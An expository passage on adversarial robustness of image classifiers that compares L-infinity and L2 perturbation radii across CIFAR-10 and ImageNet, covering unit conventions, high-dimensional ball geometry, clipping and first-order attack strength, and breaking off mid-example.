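# What an adversarial radius means: L-infinity and L2 budgets, image resolution and clean accuracy

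## Adversarial training, perturbation radii and clean accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) to make GoogLeNet misclassify it. GoogLeNet is a neural network that sorts photographs into the thousand classes of ImageNet. They computed whether raising or lowering each value in the photograph would increase the network's error, then moved every value in that direction by the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can hold. The result still looks like a panda to a person, but the network classified it as a gibbon, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes.

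Any claim that a classifier resists such attacks needs a limit on the attacker. Without one, the attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, which the classifier should label "gibbon". The usual limit is an adversarial radius, the largest change to the image that the classifier has to withstand. The size of the change is measured by a chosen norm. Papers quote the radius as a bare number, such as 8/255, 0.5 or 4, but the same number can place very different demands on a classifier.

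### Measuring a change to an image

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. The smallest possible colour image is a single pixel, with values of, say, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker changes these to 0.53, 0.16 and 0.80, the perturbation is the difference, (0.03, −0.04, 0).

The L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value, here 0.04. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or Euclidean length, here √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. Two more perturbations of the same pixel show how the norms differ.

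| Perturbation | L-infinity norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| (0.03, −0.04, 0) | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| (0.04, 0.04, 0.04) | 0.04 | 0.069 |
| (0.05, 0, 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

An L-infinity limit of 0.04 allows the attacker to use the first two rows but not the third, while an L2 limit of 0.05 allows the first and third but not the second. Changing more values by the same amount increases the L2 norm but not the L-infinity norm.

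The set of all perturbations within the radius is called a ball, whatever its shape. For an image with only three values, the L2 ball is an ordinary ball and the L-infinity ball is a cube. Here ε stands for an L-infinity radius, as is conventional, and r stands for an L2 radius. The attacked image must also remain a valid image, so most formulations, including the one in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), require every value to stay between 0 and 1.

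Real images have far more than three values. The input dimension, d, is height times width times three. Images in CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, are 32 by 32 pixels, so d is 3,072. ImageNet photographs usually enter a network at 224 by 224 pixels, so d is 150,528, which is 49 times as large. The next section covers the counterintuitive effects of high dimension on the relative size of the two balls.

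### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, θ, to make its average loss on the training images small. The loss, L, is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each image instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

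min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of allowed perturbations, normally a ball, and δ is one perturbation from it. The inner maximisation represents the attacker, who looks for the δ that increases the loss most, and the outer minimisation represents the defender, who looks for parameters that keep the loss low even under that δ.

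Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point in the ball and takes a small step that raises the loss, moving back to the nearest point in the ball if the step leaves it. It repeats this a fixed number of times, seven in their CIFAR-10 training. Repeating the step mattered. A network that they trained on single-step attacks, the kind that produced the gibbon, classified 95.1% of single-step adversarial images correctly but none of the PGD ones.

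The resulting classifier has a clean accuracy, measured on unperturbed test images, and a robust accuracy, measured under attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly for every perturbation in the set. In practice, researchers run attacks and count the images still labelled correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack may find perturbations that the others missed. At the same radius, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. A robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without both its radius and its attack. To keep results comparable, Croce and colleagues test every model with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks.

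Adversarially trained models usually have lower clean accuracy than comparable normally trained ones. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, the difference was 7.9 percentage points (87.3% versus 95.2%).

### Where the customary radii come from

The L-infinity limit comes from the precision of image files. An 8-bit file discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should not respond to changes below that threshold, however many values change at once. This argument applies to each value separately, so the L-infinity norm expresses it naturally. But the argument only justifies a radius of about 1/255, and the radii now in use are several times larger.

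The 8/255 radius on CIFAR-10 goes back to Mądry and colleagues, who trained and tested at 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. They held that the set of allowed perturbations should capture perceptual similarity, but gave no calculation deriving 8 from that principle. Researchers took a while to settle on the number. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, uses 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and an L2 radius of 0.314. Tramèr and Boneh, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, also chose 4/255.

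The origin of the L2 radius of 0.5 is less clear. It appears in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), alongside a radius of 3 for Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks* (2021) describes 0.5 as common on CIFAR-10, although its main experiments use a radius of 1.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard set up by Croce and colleagues, standardized these numbers. It tests CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, and ImageNet models at 4/255 in L-infinity. Croce and colleagues took the thresholds from the literature, with the rationale that no perturbation within the radius should change an image's true label. That rationale limits how large each radius can be, but it cannot show that two radii are equally demanding, because any pair below the limits would satisfy it.

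Earlier defences on ImageNet faced targeted attacks, in which the attacker has to push the image into one specified class, and some of that work used a radius of 16/255. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained against untargeted attacks, which succeed if the network gives any of the 999 wrong answers. They say researchers typically use smaller radii for untargeted attacks because these are harder to defend against, and image size is not part of their explanation. They tried radii from 2/255 to 7/255 and compared their method with ordinary PGD training at 4/255. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019) explicitly adopts 4/255 from their settings, *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports results at 2/255 and 4/255, and *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes 4/255 as "common practice".

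There is no comparable agreement on L2 radii for ImageNet. RobustBench had no L2 ranking for ImageNet when Croce and colleagues described it. Some training work uses a radius of 3, following the Restricted ImageNet setting. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained models only against L-infinity attacks, by default at 4/255, and then measured their robustness to L2 attacks of radius 2.

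| Data set and norm | Radius, values from 0 to 1 | Same radius, values from 0 to 255 | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 8 | Mądry and colleagues; RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 127.5 | *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*; RobustBench |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 | 4 | Shafahi and colleagues; RobustBench |
| Restricted ImageNet, L2 (training) | 3 | 765 | *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* |
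| ImageNet, L2 (evaluation) | 2 | 510 | Singh and colleagues |

Critics have called the CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 both too weak and too strong. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, reported growing concern that it is unrealistically weak, because a real attacker need not respect it. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, defences built on the same kind of limit fail when someone rotates the image or flips five pixels. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors catch nearly all the images that AutoAttack produces at that radius. The two criticisms can both be right, because the first concerns attacks that exceed the limit and the second concerns how conspicuous attacks within it are.

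### Units

Some of the confusion about radii is only bookkeeping, and it is worth clearing away early. An image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while most software rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues used both scales in one paper, with a radius of 8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. On a common scale these are 0.031 and 0.3, so the MNIST radius is the larger by a factor of nearly ten. (It cannot grow much further. As they pointed out, an attacker who may move every value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey.)

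Rescaling multiplies both norms by the same factor, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them as long as both numbers are on the same scale. Often, though, the numbers are on different scales. Shafahi and colleagues, for example, compare an L2 radius of 3 on the 0-to-1 scale with an L-infinity radius of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. They state both scales, but a reader who compares the two numbers without converting them will be wrong by a factor of 255.

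Writing radii as decimals introduces smaller errors. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) lists its CIFAR-10 radius as 0.032, which is 8/255 (0.0314) rounded up, and *When NAS Meets Robustness* gives 4/255 as 0.015, although 0.016 is closer. The L2 radius of 0.314 from 2018 is 80/255, though it can be mistaken for the L-infinity radius 8/255 with the decimal point misplaced.

A radius in normalised units is harder to convert back to pixel values. Before an image enters a network, software commonly subtracts an average from each value and divides the result by a standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 8/255 in the image becomes about 0.125 at the network's input, and a paper could correctly report either number. If the three colour channels have different standard deviations, a ball in normalised units is not a ball in the original image, because the attacker can change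 one colour more than another.

Some of the earliest radii in the field are not fractions of a 0-to-1 range, although Galloway and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that a radius in decimal form always is. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.1, but on preprocessed data with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so nobody can convert the figure without knowing what the preprocessing did. Their panda example has a stated radius of 0.007, which would be nearly two of the 255 steps in a 0-to-1 range. It was actually one step, because GoogLeNet's input scale is about twice as wide. From here on, all radii refer to values from 0 to 1 unless otherwise stated.

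### Two radii on CIFAR-10, and one on ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, both 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 are standard radii, and networks trained for the L2 radius tend to keep more of their clean accuracy. In Croce and colleagues' rankings, the leading entries in the two norms had the same architecture and came from the same researchers, with clean accuracy of 92.23% in L-infinity and 95.74% in L2. This gap could mean that L2 robustness is easier to obtain without losing clean accuracy, but it could equally mean that 0.5 is an easier radius to defend against than 8/255, in which case we can learn little about the norms from the comparison.

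One published conversion points to the second reading. Shafahi and colleagues call an L2 radius of 3 roughly equivalent to an L-infinity radius of 2/255 on ImageNet. They do not derive this, but a perturbation that moves all 150,528 values in an image by 2/255 has an L2 norm of 3.04. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 matches an L-infinity radius of 8/255 with an L2 radius of 1.74, more than three times the customary 0.5. This way of matching the two norms is open to dispute, since it counts only the perturbations in the L-infinity ball with the largest L2 norm.

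Comparing data sets raises a similar difficulty. A radius of 4/255 on ImageNet allows half as much change to each value as 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but the attacker has 49 times as many values to change. Croce and colleagues apply 4/255 to every ImageNet model regardless of its input size, reasoning that the L-infinity limit constrains each value independently. Singh and colleagues observe that a higher resolution gives the attacker more power at a fixed L-infinity radius. If they are right, 4/255 on ImageNet may be more than half as demanding as 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and could even be harder.

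## The size and shape of L-infinity and L2 balls in many dimensions

Shafahi and colleagues' conversion matches the two balls by their longest perturbations. Matching them by volume or by the length of a typical perturbation gives a smaller L2 radius. The choice matters because, at the radii in common use, neither ball contains the other.

### When one ball contains the other

Suppose the largest change in a perturbation δ has size m, so that its L-infinity norm is m. The sum of the squared changes is at least m², because it includes the largest one, and at most d·m², because none of the d squares exceeds m². Taking square roots gives

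‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

The first inequality means that the L-infinity ball of radius ε (the cube) contains the L2 ball of radius ε. The two touch at the centres of the cube's faces, where only one value has changed. The second inequality means that the cube fits inside the L2 ball of radius ε√d and touches it at the corners, where every value has changed by ε. An L2 ball with a radius between ε and ε√d neither contains the cube nor fits inside it. For ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, that range is 0.031 to 1.74, and the customary L2 radius of 0.5 is well within it.

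If nothing more is known about the classifier, these inclusions give the only guarantees that carry over from one norm to the other. A CIFAR-10 classifier that withstands every perturbation in the 8/255 cube also withstands L2 perturbations up to 0.031. One that withstands L2 perturbations up to 0.5 also withstands L-infinity perturbations up to 0.5/√3,072, or 2.3/255. Both guaranteed radii are much smaller than the customary ones. The first guarantee can be close to the best available. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a problem in which the decision boundary most robust in L-infinity has L2 adversarial examples at a distance of order 1/√d.

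The diameter of a ball is the distance between its two farthest points. In L2 distance it is 2ε√d for the cube and 2r for the L2 ball, so the customary CIFAR-10 radii give diameters of 3.48 and 1. Matching diameters means setting the L2 radius to the distance from the cube's center to its corners, a fairly common convention. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) pairs an L2 radius of 5 with an L-infinity radius of 3/255 on 224-by-224 images on this basis, although the exact corner distance is 4.56. *When cheap gradients fail* (2026) sets its L2 budget to κ√d, where κ is the largest change to a single value that would still be imperceptible. It also supports this formula by arguing that Gaussian noise with standard deviation κ has an L2 length close to κ√d, so a detector that uses only L2 length could not distinguish an attack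 within this budget from ordinary noise.

### Volume and the equal-volume radius

The cube has sides of length 2ε, so its volume is (2ε)^d. The volume of the L2 ball is

π^(d/2) · r^d / Γ(d/2 + 1)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions (Γ(n + 1) = n! for whole n). The gamma function eventually grows much faster than π^(d/2), so the largest L2 ball that fits in a cube fills less and less of it as the dimension rises. It fills 79% of a square, 52% of an ordinary cube and 0.25% of a ten-dimensional one. At the dimension of CIFAR-10 the share is about 10^-4,390, and nearly all of the cube's volume lies outside the ball, towards the corners.

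Setting the two volumes equal and solving for r gives the equal-volume radius:

r = (2ε/√π) · Γ(d/2 + 1)^(1/d)

Stirling's formula approximates Γ(d/2 + 1) as √(πd) · (d/2e)^(d/2), where e is about 2.718. The d-th root of this is √(d/2e) multiplied by (πd)^(1/2d). The second factor is only 1.0015 for CIFAR-10 and even closer to 1 for larger images, which leaves

r ≈ ε · √(2d/πe) ≈ 0.484 · ε · √d

A third way to match the balls is to use the typical L2 length of a random point in the cube. If each value moves by a random amount between −ε and ε, its squared change averages ε²/3, so the perturbation's L2 length is near ε√(d/3), or 0.577·ε·√d. The length varies little because the many independent squares average out, and its standard deviation is 0.8% of its mean on CIFAR-10 and 0.12% on ImageNet.

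| Image size | d | L-infinity radius ε | Equal-volume L2 radius | L2 length of a random point of the cube | L2 distance to a corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 8/255 | 1.68 | 2.01 | 3.48 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 2.95 | 3.51 | 6.09 |
| 384 × 384 | 442,368 | 4/255 | 5.05 | 6.02 | 10.43 |

Every length in the table is proportional to ε, so readers can scale the values for other radii. All three measures grow with √d and differ by constant factors of at most about 2.07.

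On CIFAR-10, the L2 radius of 0.5 is smaller than all three L2 radii matched to an L-infinity radius of 8/255. By volume, it corresponds to an L-infinity radius of 4.7/255. On ImageNet, the L2 radius of 3 used in some training work is almost exactly the equal-volume match for 4/255. If volume measured difficulty, the usual radii would make L2 attacks easier to resist than L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, and nearly as hard to resist on ImageNet.

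### How each budget can be spent

However the two radii are matched, the two limits allow an attacker different changes. With an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the attacker can change one value by 0.5, which is half of the full range. The same budget also allows changing 254 of the 3,072 values by 8/255 each, since √254 × 8/255 is about 0.5, or changing all of them by about 2.3/255. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the attacker can change every value by up to 8/255, but no value by more than that.

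An attacker therefore has to divide an L2 budget among the values in an image, whereas an L-infinity budget applies to each value separately. *Square Attack* (2019) searches for adversarial examples by making random changes to square patches of an image. Under an L-infinity budget it can change a patch without regard to the rest of the image, but once it has used up an L2 budget, it has to erase the perturbation in one patch to make a stronger one elsewhere.

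Random points of the two balls also differ. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional L2 ball lies close to its surface. At the dimension of CIFAR-10, shrinking the radius by 1% leaves about 4 parts in 10^14 of the volume. A random point of the ball with radius 0.5 therefore has a length of almost exactly 0.5, and its individual changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.3/255. The largest of the 3,072 changes is typically around 8.5/255, just outside the customary cube. About a fifth of this L2 ball lies inside the cube, but hardly any of the cube lies inside the L2 ball, because a random point of the cube is twice as long as the L2 limit allows.

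### The overlap of balls with equal volume

In *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020) chose L-infinity and L2 attacks "of similar strength" by giving the two balls equal volume. For CIFAR-10, they used a radius of 0.031 for L-infinity and 0.83 for L2. They proved that the share of each ball's volume that lies inside the other approaches zero as the dimension grows.

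The proof turns the overlap into a probability. Scale the cube so that ε = 1 and draw a point from it at random. The share of the cube that lies inside the L2 ball is the probability that the point's squared L2 length is at most the squared equal-volume radius. Dividing both by d, the average of the squared values has to be at most 2/(πe), or 0.234, when its expected value is 1/3. With three values this happens often. With thousands of values the average hardly strays from 1/3, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such deviations, limits the probability to about

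exp(−(2/(πe) − 1/3)² · d)

The theorem is correct, but the numbers in Araujo and colleagues' table do not follow from this bound. The table gives an overlap of 10^-578 for CIFAR-10, while the printed exponent gives about 10^-13. The cause is probably a slip in the calculation, because all four entries match the formula in the proof if the equal-volume radius is left unsquared and 2/3 replaces 1/3.

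Hoeffding's bound is itself loose, and a large-deviation estimate comes much closer to the true overlap. It reweights the uniform distribution by exp(−λu²), where u is a value of the random point, and chooses λ so that u² averages what the L2 ball requires. For CIFAR-10 that average is 0.2349 (slightly above the limiting 0.2342) and λ is 1.28. The probability is then roughly

exp(−d·I) / (λσ√(2πd))

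where σ is the standard deviation of u² under the new weights and I, the rate of decay, is 0.0596. The exponential comes to about 10^-79.5 and the denominator to about 45, so the overlap is about 10^-81. Frühwirth and Prochno (2024), in *Sharp concentration phenomena in high-dimensional Orlicz balls*, derive formulas of this kind for a broader family of balls, and point out that ordinary large-deviation results give the exponential but not the factor in front.

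| Dimension | Published bound on the overlap | Bound from the printed exponent | Recalculated overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 (exact geometry) |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 10^-578 | 10^-13 | about 10^-81 |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 10^-28,946 | 10^-642 | about 10^-3,957 |

The published figures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet cannot be valid upper bounds, because the overlap exceeds them. The overlap is still negligible, so the correction does not change the theorem's conclusion about volume.

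A small change in the radius reverses the message, which does weaken it. Schechtman and Schmuckenschläger found the general pattern in 1991, as Kabluchko and Prochno (2020) recount in *The maximum entropy principle and volumetric properties of Orlicz balls*. In high dimensions, the L2 ball covers almost none of the cube when its radius is below a threshold and almost all of it when the radius is above. By their formula, the threshold is 1.193 times the equal-volume radius. This equals the typical distance from the cube's center to a random point in it, ε√(d/3), which is 1.00 for 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Raising the L2 radius from 0.98 to 1.03 increases the covered share of the cube from under 1% to over 99%.

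Covering the L2 ball with a growing cube is harder, because a single large change puts a point outside the cube. Sonnleitner and Thäle (2023), in *A note on critical intersections of classical and Schatten p-balls*, showed that no fixed enlargement factor is enough for every number of dimensions d. Starting from equal volumes, the cube has to grow by a factor of about 0.684·√(ln d), which is 1.9 for CIFAR-10. For an L2 radius of 0.5, it has to reach about 9.2/255. The customary 8/255 is close to this, which is why that cube contains a fifth of the L2 ball, although the equal-volume cube contains almost none of it.

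Araujo and colleagues conclude from the theorem that a defence against all L-infinity attacks is unlikely to work against L2 attacks. They acknowledge that the argument treats adversarial examples as uniformly spread, and they use experiments to show that real ones are no more favourable to such a defence. But the theorem only describes where the L-infinity guarantee applies. A classifier can also be correct outside the region its training covered, and in their experiments adversarial training in either norm gave partial protection against attacks in the other.

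### Volume as a measure of strength

Multiplying a radius by k multiplies the volume of its ball by k^d, so in these dimensions volume exaggerates every difference in radius. The equal-volume L2 radius for 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is 1.69 times the customary 0.5. In 3,072 dimensions, this makes the cube's volume about 10^697 times that of the L2 ball of radius 0.5, but that figure contains no more information than the ratio of 1.69. On ImageNet, a 2% change of radius changes the volume by a factor of about 10^1,295. An L2 radius of 3 closely matches 4/255, at 1.9% above the exact equal-volume radius, yet the L2 ball has about 10^1,200 times the volume of the cube. Volumes also can't be compared between data sets, because a volume in 3,072 dimensions and one in 150,528 have different units, like a length and an area.

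Volume can be useful for comparing regions with irregular shapes. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses it to compare certified regions, which are sets of perturbations that provably don't change a defended model's prediction. But a region with more volume may not include the perturbation an attacker would choose.

A more basic objection to volume is that an attacker looks for the worst point in the ball, and a region with almost no volume can contain it. For a CIFAR-10 image near a flat decision boundary, with an L2 radius of 0.5, the boundary has to be at least 0.5 away to keep the whole ball on the correct side, but a distance of 0.021 is enough to keep 99% of the ball's volume there. The second distance follows from a formula in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), in which the distance needed for any fixed share of the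 volume is proportional to r/√d. The same work analyses a theoretical classification problem in which the trade-off between robustness and accuracy persists in high dimensions if the classifier has to withstand every perturbation. If it may fail on a fixed share of the ball, however small, the trade-off disappears as d grows. The accuracy a classifier loses by withstanding the worst case may therefore have little to do with the ball's volume.

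Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, put a bound on how rarely random sampling finds an adversarial example. If a flat boundary lies at distance a from the image, a random point of an L2 ball of radius R lands on the wrong side with probability at most

½ · (1 − a²/R²)^(d/2)

On CIFAR-10, if the radius of an L2 ball is twice the distance to a flat decision boundary, a random point in the ball has a probability below 10^-192 of lying across the boundary, even though an attacker can cross it with a perturbation half as long as the radius.

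They also tested real networks, each trained to separate two CIFAR-10 classes. For every image on which a gradient-based attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from balls with a radius larger than the smallest successful attack. In the median pair of classes, at least one random perturbation succeeded on 0.17% of these test images when the radius was twice the attack's length, 2.6% at five times and 41% at ten times. On ImageNet, at ten times the attack's length, at least one succeeded on only 2.5% of images with one standard network and 1.4% with another.

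The CIFAR-10 results support the distinction between searching and sampling, but they do not fit the flat-boundary bound closely. At ten times the distance, the bound limits the success rate to about 10^-7 per draw, or 0.02% over 2,000 draws, far below the observed 41%. Either the boundaries curve towards the images or the attack often missed the nearest adversarial example.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, compared random and worst-case perturbations in both norms. They found that for a flat or nearly flat boundary with a typical orientation, random noise begins to change the label at a radius of order √d times the worst-case radius, in L-infinity as well as L2. With the cutoff set where 1.5% of random draws change the label, and with one fitted constant, their formula gives ratios of about 158 for the cube and 198 for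 the L2 ball at ImageNet's dimension. Their measurements on 200 ImageNet images with VGG-19 agreed well with these predictions. The L-infinity result does not hold for every orientation, however. If a classifier uses only one value of the image, random noise from the cube does about as well as a deliberate attack, because the problem is effectively one-dimensional.

The share of a ball that a classifier gets wrong can still be worth knowing. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed it as a measure of robustness because finding one adversarial example does not show how common failures are. It suits applications where disturbances arise by chance and some risk is acceptable. An adversarial radius is a stricter measure, since a single failure anywhere in the ball counts against the classifier.

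### What clipping to valid pixel values changes

The formulas so far ignore the requirement that an attacked image keep its values between 0 and 1. In L-infinity, a value x can move down by at most the smaller of ε and x, and up by at most the smaller of ε and 1 − x. Values at least ε away from both 0 and 1 can still move by the full ε in either direction. Each value at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, which halves the volume of the allowed set.

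Suppose that a tenth of the values in a CIFAR-10 image, 307 of them, are exactly 0 or 1. Clipping then divides the volume of the cube by 2^307, or about 10^92, and by symmetry it divides the volume of the L2 ball by the same factor. But every value can still move by ε in at least one direction, so the longest perturbation in the cube still has an L2 length of 1.74. The cube's diameter falls by only about 4%. The attacker may lose a useful direction at some of the 307 values, but we can't tell how much that matters from the change in volume.

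The order of operations also matters in L2. Suppose an attack adds (0.04, 0.03, 0), which has an L2 length of 0.05, to three values of 0.98, 0.50 and 0.50. The first value can rise only to 1, so clipping reduces the perturbation to (0.02, 0.03, 0), with a length of 0.036, and leaves more than a quarter of the budget unused. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (Rauber and Bethge, 2020) showed how to calculate exactly how much to enlarge a perturbation so that it has the intended length after clipping. In this example the factor is 1.53, which gives (0.02, 0.046, 0) after clipping and restores the length to 0.05.

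*Square Attack* likewise includes a step that reuses L2 budget lost to clipping. *How Much Do ℓ_1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) treats a related problem, with a limit on the sum of all changes as well as a cap on each one. Clipping a finished perturbation to the cap wastes budget that the attack could have used on other values, so the method enforces both limits and the valid range at every step of the search. An L2 attack that doesn't reuse the budget lost to clipping will be weaker than its stated radius allows, and the classifier will look more robust than it is. An L-infinity attack has no budget to reallocate, because changing one value by less than the limit doesn't allow a larger change to another.

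## How much damage an attacker can do with each budget

An attacker uses only the worst point in a ball, so we can compare two budgets by how much each lets the attacker raise the loss. For small radii, this increase is simple to work out and depends on the classifier as well as the radius.

### The best perturbation in each norm

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It is a list of d numbers, one for each value in the image, and each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. A small perturbation δ changes the loss by approximately

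g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

This is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a constant slope across the whole ball.

With an L-infinity budget, the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately between −ε and ε. The best choice is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative, which is ε times the sign of the gradient. This is the single-step attack that made the model classify the panda as a gibbon. Each δᵢ then adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss, for a total of ε‖g‖₁, where the L1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values |gᵢ|.

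With an L2 budget of r, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits g·δ to r‖g‖₂. The attacker raises the loss by this amount by moving along the gradient, with δ = r·g/‖g‖₂. This spends most of the budget on values with a large gradient, whereas the L-infinity attacker changes all values equally, regardless of how much they affect the loss.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) gives a general rule that covers both results. For every Lp norm (the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the changes), the loss rises by the radius times the gradient's dual norm, which is the Lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The dual of L-infinity is therefore L1, and L2 is its own dual.

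The same norms give the distance to a decision boundary. A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b and picks a class by its sign. The score's gradient is w everywhere, so the approximation is exact. The smallest perturbation that brings the score to zero has size |w·x + b| divided by the dual norm of w.

Take a one-pixel image (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) and a classifier with w = (2, −1, 2) and b = −2.1. The score is 1.0 − 0.2 + 1.6 − 2.1 = 0.3. The L1 norm of w is 5 and its L2 norm is 3. An L-infinity attacker therefore needs a radius of 0.3/5 = 0.06 and uses the perturbation (−0.06, 0.06, −0.06). An L2 attacker needs 0.3/3 = 0.10 and uses (−0.067, 0.033, −0.067). Other weights with the same L2 norm give a different L-infinity distance:

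| Weights w | L1 norm | L2 norm | L-infinity distance at a score of 0.3 | L2 distance at a score of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| (2, −1, 2) | 5 | 3 | 0.060 | 0.100 |
| (1.73, 1.73, 1.73) | 5.20 | 3 | 0.058 | 0.100 |

The three classifiers are equally robust in L2, but the one that relies on a single value withstands a 73% larger L-infinity radius than the one that spreads its weight evenly.

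*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) uses the same formula for a neural network, with the gap between the scores of two classes. With more than two classes, the nearest wrong class can also depend on the norm.

### The exchange rate

An L2 budget and an L-infinity budget do the same first-order damage when r‖g‖₂ = ε‖g‖₁. The exchange rate is therefore

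r/ε = ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂

The exchange rate, which is the gradient's L1 norm divided by its L2 norm, is 1 if only one value in the image affects the loss, and √d if all d values affect it equally. If the entries of the gradient follow a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. The L1 norm is then close to 0.80·σ·d and the L2 norm close to σ√d, so the exchange rate is about 0.80√d.

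| Gradient | Exchange rate, CIFAR-10 | L2 radius matching 8/255 | Exchange rate, ImageNet | L2 radius matching 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value matters | 1 | 0.031 | 1 | 0.016 |
| Gaussian entries | 44 | 1.39 | 310 | 4.86 |
| All values matter equally | 55 | 1.74 | 388 | 6.09 |

If the loss gradient is Gaussian, an L2 attack with the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5 raises the loss only 36% as much as an L-infinity attack with radius 8/255. If the L2 radius were increased until the two balls had equal volume, the L2 attack would raise the loss 61% as much.

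The two customary CIFAR-10 radii would do equal damage at an exchange rate of 15.9. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, use the square of the exchange rate, (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², as the gradient's effective dimension, roughly the number of values that contribute to it. An exchange rate of 15.9 corresponds to 254 of the image's 3,072 values, so the two radii do equal damage only if the network's sensitivity is concentrated in about a twelfth of the image.

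### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The exchange rate also helps explain why robustness can reduce clean accuracy, and why the reduction depends on the norm. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* analyses a toy problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one fairly reliable feature, which equals y with probability p (say 95%) and −y otherwise, and d weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With η = 3/√d, a single weak feature is almost useless when d is large. But the average of all d weak features has a mean three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier therefore relies on the weak features.

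An L-infinity attacker with ε = 2η can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The averaging classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time.

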